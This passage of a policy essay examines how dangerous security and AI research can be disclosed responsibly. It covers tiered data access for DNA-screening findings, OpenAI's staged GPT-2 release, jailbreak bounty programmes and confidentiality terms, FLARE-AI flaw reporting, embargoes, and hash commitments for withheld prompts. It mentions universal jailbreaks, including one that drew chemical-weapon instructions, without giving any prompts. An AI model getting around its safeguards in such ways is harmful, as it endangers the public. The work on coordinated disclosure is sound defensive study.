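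It may also have helped that IBBIS is not part of a government. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential report on such research, pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States can classify only American research, and Fouchier worked in the Netherlands. A nonprofit can more easily serve researchers in many countries, though export controls may still limit what it sends abroad.

As DNA companies update their software, a list of sequences that the old version missed becomes less useful to anyone who wants to misuse it, so IBBIS may one day be able to release it. Instructions for altering a virus remain dangerous regardless of these updates.

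Most journals were unprepared for such decisions in 2012. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those, or about 12, had a written policy on research that others could misuse, and one editor seemed to think a "dual-use" policy meant having two methods of peer review.

### Who controls access, and who gets it

A committee that controls access to data can exclude critics as well as people who would misuse it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how such committees have handled human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They can take months to decide on a request, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions, some apparently aimed at research the committee disliked.

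IBBIS's promise to give reasons is an improvement, but an applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS, and Microsoft's description includes no deadline or outside appeal. IBBIS is not neutral in a dispute about the paper, because Alexanian co-wrote it and Microsoft funds the scheme. Someone who suspects an error has to request the data from an organisation that may not welcome the finding and, depending on the terms of the agreement, may be unable to publish the evidence. Journals could reduce this problem by hearing appeals themselves and guaranteeing the right to publish corrections that reveal no hazardous details.

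Identity checks can favour well-known universities. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) warns that common measures of legitimacy disadvantage researchers at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. It recommends flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge each case. Alexanian said IBBIS looks for reasons to keep people out rather than reasons to let them in. That should help applicants without famous employers, provided the committee follows this approach. Some scientists may not apply at all. One interviewee said researchers might hesitate to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their interests.

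### Leaks and costs

IBBIS cannot recall files after sending them to a user, and a confidentiality agreement only helps it act after a breach. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore prefer trusted research environments for the most sensitive data. Researchers run their code on a secure computer, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY.

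For data that people may download, the paper suggests hidden marks that identify the source of a leak, and decoys, fake records that reveal an intruder. Both could interfere with replication. A mark must not reduce the quality of the data, and an honest researcher who analysed a decoy by mistake could get a wrong result.

A leak of the Paraphrase files would matter more for some tiers than for others. The team built its code from publicly available tools, and AI agents have become much better at rebuilding code from a description. The screening results would be harder to recreate, because recreating them also requires the screening software.

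It is hard to know how many people would misuse the files. In the NPR report that Michigan Public republished, James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people trying to cause harm this way may be close to zero. But his figure includes only orders that aroused suspicion, and the study was about orders that would not. If he is right, the files need less protection, but secrecy would also last longer, because fewer people would be looking for the same flaw.

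Restricted access costs more than a public repository because someone has to vet the users, and few authors have a company like Microsoft to pay for it. In one of Carter and Butchello's case studies, an unnamed small organisation wanted to share data and a tool from a study of DNA screening. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly to pay lawyers for help with user agreements and export rules.

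Few biology papers may need such a scheme. Researchers who reviewed 3,444 progress reports on NIH-funded projects from 2009 flagged 2.9% as possibly open to misuse. In a separate review of 734 research registrations, the first screening flagged 1.6%, and a closer look found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public. The share would be much higher in offensive AI safety research, where most papers aim to describe an attack, so sending them all to an expert committee would be impractical.

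Academic promotion is another obstacle to restricted access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author serves on promotion committees at a university, reports that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. Most would give less credit for a tool that people must apply to use, even though it costs the laboratory more to maintain. Unless journals and funders reward such releases, researchers will have little reason to choose them.

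### Two proposals from 2026

Both of the 2026 papers propose permanent systems, so that authors would not have to negotiate their own. Carter and Butchello wrote theirs for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. Their system sorts AI tools for biology into four levels of risk. A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1, and a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked with new laboratory data would be at level 4.

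The rules also depend on whether people can download the model or only use it through a hosted service, where the developer can monitor its use.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use the hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identified users who also have a reason | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
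| 4 (high) | Identified users with a specific project that needs the model | Identified users who also have a reason |

Above level 1, a developer that hosts a model can therefore apply the checks for the next level down. At level 4, someone who wants the full model may have to show funding documents or name a colleague who can confirm the project. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

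Hosting could also help reviewers of attack papers. Authors could keep the templates private while letting reviewers run an attack on a chosen model and read its answers. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but it would not fully replace confidential access because reviewers could not inspect the code for mistakes.

The NTI framework draws on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop. It reflects what experienced people expect to work, not measured results. One case study shows how much publishers matter. A US national laboratory had kept private a detailed model of how diseases spread, and found very few journals willing to publish results from it.

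Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict access to some of the data that AI models learn from. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4, and the great majority of biological data would be at level 0, which has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users would need permission, and the provider would record what they did. Level 2 covers data on viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and users would also have to prove their identity. Levels 3 and 4 cover data on what makes human viruses spread or cause severe disease, with level 4 reserved for variants more dangerous than those found in nature. Researchers would need approval for their intended use at level 3 and would be screened in advance at level 4. At both levels they would work in a trusted research environment.

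There is some evidence that such restrictions would make models less capable. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. But some models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels will need revision if this approach keeps improving.

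The proposal applies only to new data. It would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists would then need to share data quickly. A shorter version appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026).

To avoid the problems with the NIH committees, Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent national board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. The rules would apply to companies as well as to publicly funded scientists. The government would pay for a shared research environment that small laboratories could use. Some existing environments keep a public log of every analysis run on the real data. If a result were disputed, outsiders could use such a log to see which analyses the authors had run, even if they could not see the data.

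## Staged disclosure: from GPT-2 to jailbreak reports

Besides limiting who may see a dangerous result, authors can release it in stages. The best-known early attempt in AI was OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and the largest wrote the most coherent text. In February OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, lists the four stages.

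| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector for such texts |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI studied how people used the smaller versions and gave others time to prepare. An embargo on a software flaw can end when a patch is ready, but GPT-2 had no flaw to patch, so defenders could only build detectors and teach readers to be more suspicious. OpenAI's November detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, though Solaiman and colleagues warned that attackers could adapt.

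### What the nine months achieved

OpenAI could not keep such a model out of reach for the whole nine months. In August, students at Brown University published a similar model of their own, partly to show that it was possible. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI tried to find out how far other teams had got and mostly failed, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. By November it accepted that secrecy would no longer work. It had already described the model and released smaller versions, so motivated people could rebuild the largest.

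OpenAI also monitored public forums for misuse, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, but no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not see from public forums what governments or organised criminals were doing in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

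It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any misuse, since amateurs did nothing visible with the smaller versions either. The last stage probably mattered least. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, showed people hand-picked fake news articles written by GPT-2. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from both larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. So from August, anyone who wanted convincing fake news could download a model nearly as good as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

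One objection is that the delay mostly hindered researchers. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called Grover, found that it was good at recognising machine-written news and argued that releasing such models helps defenders. OpenAI replied that a release also helps people who would misuse the model and that detectors can fail. It partnered with four organisations to study GPT-2, but the negotiations were long. Its standard agreement required partners to show OpenAI their manuscript 30 days before submitting it, although OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds.

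OpenAI's own assessment supports much of this objection. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staging mainly affected attackers with little or moderate skill. The most capable attackers could rebuild the model, while academic researchers without the computing power to do so had to wait. The objection is weaker for the first few months, when nobody knew how people would use such a model. The sample texts released in May also let outsiders work on detection without the model itself.

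According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some researchers still recommend staged releases, but these releases can fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, the files needed to run the model. The weights leaked after 12 days. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because testers chosen by a developer may fear losing access if they share unflattering results.

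### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Researchers who jailbreak a model depend on its developer too, but they have a better reason to wait before publishing than OpenAI had with GPT-2. A developer can usually block a jailbreak on its own service once it knows about it, but someone at the company has to accept the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the reporting channels available as of August 2026 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Some are bounty programmes, which pay researchers for the flaws they find.

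| Developer | Where researchers can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance by OpenAI, a confidentiality agreement, no publication without consent |
| Anthropic | A bounty programme for the same weapons | Acceptance by Anthropic, a confidentiality agreement, no publication without consent |
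| Anthropic | An open programme for cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement, and publication after coordinating the date |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | Its disclosure rules exclude jailbreaks | – |

The confidentiality agreements have no end date. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher may therefore be unable to publish a jailbreak that the company fixed long ago. It is also unclear whether the researcher is allowed to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The GPT-2 agreement was narrower, because OpenAI could block a partner's paper only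 for safety reasons.

The company that receives a report also decides how serious the jailbreak is, often using unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models resist attacks, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In his experience, companies listen to the nonprofit's reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

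Some reports get no assessment. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, to the address that SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Futurism reports that when Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned leading developers about a universal jailbreak, some did not respond and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

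Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the changes they propose, which would bring credit and payment to people who, like them, find and report jailbreaks. Their quotations from the programme rules are easy to check, but their explanation for the silence is more speculative. They suggest that companies avoid acknowledging reports because a record of known risks might help someone sue them, but an overloaded inbox could also explain the silence.

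Google believes a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That is plausible for the underlying weakness, which often remains after a developer blocks one prompt. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and Google's feedback buttons don't let researchers explain the method. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's security programme does accept reports on three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

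Keeping a jailbreak confidential until the developer blocks it protects the public, since anyone could use it once it was published. A bounty programme may also need confidentiality because it tests safeguards that the company has not yet introduced, as in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Neither reason justifies silence once the safeguard is in use and the jailbreak no longer works. Leaving the prompts out of the published report would address most of the remaining risk that someone will adapt the old jailbreak.

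Anthropic is less secretive about cyberattacks than about weapons. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic then opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak, report it to other companies, and publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Anthropic has a similar rule for ordinary security flaws, so its secrecy about weapons is the exception.

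Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Much of the danger in a paper on weapons capable of mass killing lies in the model's answers, which researchers can leave out, so it may need less secrecy than its subject suggests.

Companies have also begun to work on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic writes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), the scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. SecurityBrief UK reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs. Reviewers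 could use a published scale to question both authors who call an attack too dangerous to share and companies that call it trivial, though so far the scale covers only cyberattacks.

### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a conscientious researcher has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The team saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much the companies use the agreement.

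Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free online form for reporting AI flaws, with advice from 49 experts. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing such material can be illegal, the form directs people who have found it to the appropriate authorities. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and gets a standard report that other organisations' software can read. They can download it and send it themselves, or select developers, databases and public bodies to receive it. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

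One of the recipients is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a warning. Researchers therefore don't have to work out for themselves which other products share the weakness. Companies may also be more likely to answer CERT/CC than a researcher they don't know.

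Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried the form on real flaws, but nobody had yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to check who is reporting, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay them a bounty funded by the developers, and report how long each developer took to fix its models. Companies would no longer grade their own failures. But the clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks in one place and depend on money from the companies it assessed.

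Until it exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for narrower confidentiality agreements. Companies could keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected developers.

### Reports, embargoes and paper deadlines

A confidentiality agreement can prevent authors from submitting a paper for peer review. If the agreement covers all findings, sending them to a conference may breach it, even though reviewers must keep submissions confidential. Authors who want to publish should get written permission for both peer review and publication before they sign, or choose a reporting channel that doesn't require a confidentiality agreement. After signing, they may need the company's consent even to tell reviewers that the jailbreak exists.

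Authors without such an agreement can show reviewers the report they sent, its date and any replies. This lets reviewers distinguish a team that waited three months for an answer from one that wrote to the developer the night before the deadline. Authors can also retest the jailbreak and record whether it still works on a named version of the model. For anonymous review, they have to remove names from the correspondence. FLARE-AI's report suits anonymous review because people can generate it without identifying themselves. Authors can send reviewers the prompts and code separately if the conference accepts confidential files.

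An embargo seldom conflicts with the submission deadline, since a confidential submission doesn't make the details public. Problems arise if the authors want to post a preprint, the conference publishes files during review, or the paper is due to appear before a fix is ready. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, set a limit of 135 days for the software flaws that Anthropic reports to others. A team that reported a jailbreak on the day of USENIX Security's August deadline could wait 135 days and still publish in January.

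If the developer needs more time, the authors can ask the conference for a later publication date or leave out the parts that make the attack work. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* gives sensible grounds for changing the date. The company may publish earlier if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress. It may wait longer if installing the patch is unusually complex or the flaw affects an unusually large number of systems.

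If no developer responds, the authors can turn to CERT/CC and state when they intend to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the 12 reporting systems include a question about publication plans, although the people who handle reports consider the answer critical for deciding which reports to deal with first.

A developer should not be able to block a paper by ignoring it. In software, private warnings seem to delay attacks more than they prevent them, and the delay helps little if nobody is working on a fix. After the announced date, the authors can reasonably publish the finding, the success rates and a general description of the method, and say whom they contacted and when. Publishing the prompts as well might force the developer to act, but anyone could use them until it did.

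### Proving later what the authors had

If authors withhold their prompts, readers can't even be sure that the prompts existed when the paper came out. Authors can settle this narrow point with a hash commitment, as the Megamos Crypto researchers did for their withheld paper:

1. They put the withheld material, such as prompts and logs, into a file and add a long random string.
2. They compute the file's hash with a secure function such as SHA-3 and print it in the paper.
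3. They keep the file exactly as it is, because changing a single character would change the hash.
4. When the danger has passed, they publish the file. Anyone can then compute its hash and compare it with the printed one.

The authors publish c = H(m, r), where H is a hash function, m is the withheld material and r is the random string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from c to m. If m is a single short prompt, the random string also stops a reader from hashing a million likely prompts to find a match, because the reader would have to guess r as well. The hash function must also resist collisions, which rules out MD5.

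Anthropic used such commitments in April 2026, when a post by Carlini and colleagues described software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the post discussed some without naming the software and gave SHA-3 hashes of the withheld documents. Readers could not check the claims at the time, but they can use the hashes to detect any change to the documents if Anthropic later publishes them.

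Anthropic now maintains a public ledger of software flaws, which contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, and names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document describes a flaw and the steps for reproducing it, but includes only a hash of the exploit file. Anthropic can therefore publish the document, keep the exploit file private and still prove later which file it had. Researchers reporting a jailbreak could treat their attack templates in the same way. Anthropic also leaves every hash on the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. Without such a rule, a team could publish hashes of a thousand guesses, reveal the few that turned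 out to be right and delete the others.

A commitment doesn't show whether the contents are any good. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their files "could be empty". The evidence that the flaws Anthropic found are real comes from outside security firms, which reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them, and from maintainers, who have patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported. The number of hashes can also overstate the number of distinct flaws, because Anthropic later discovered that many of its findings were duplicates.

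The date also needs independent support. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider can rely only on the date when someone else saw or archived the hash. A hash in a submitted paper is better evidence because the conference records when the paper arrived.

The hash of a withheld file does not show that the attack succeeded as often as the authors report or that they warned a developer, and they may never release the file. Reviewers who receive the file in confidence can provide some of the missing evidence by testing the attack and confirming that the file's hash matches the one in the paper. If the authors later publish the file, readers can check that it is the one the reviewers tested.
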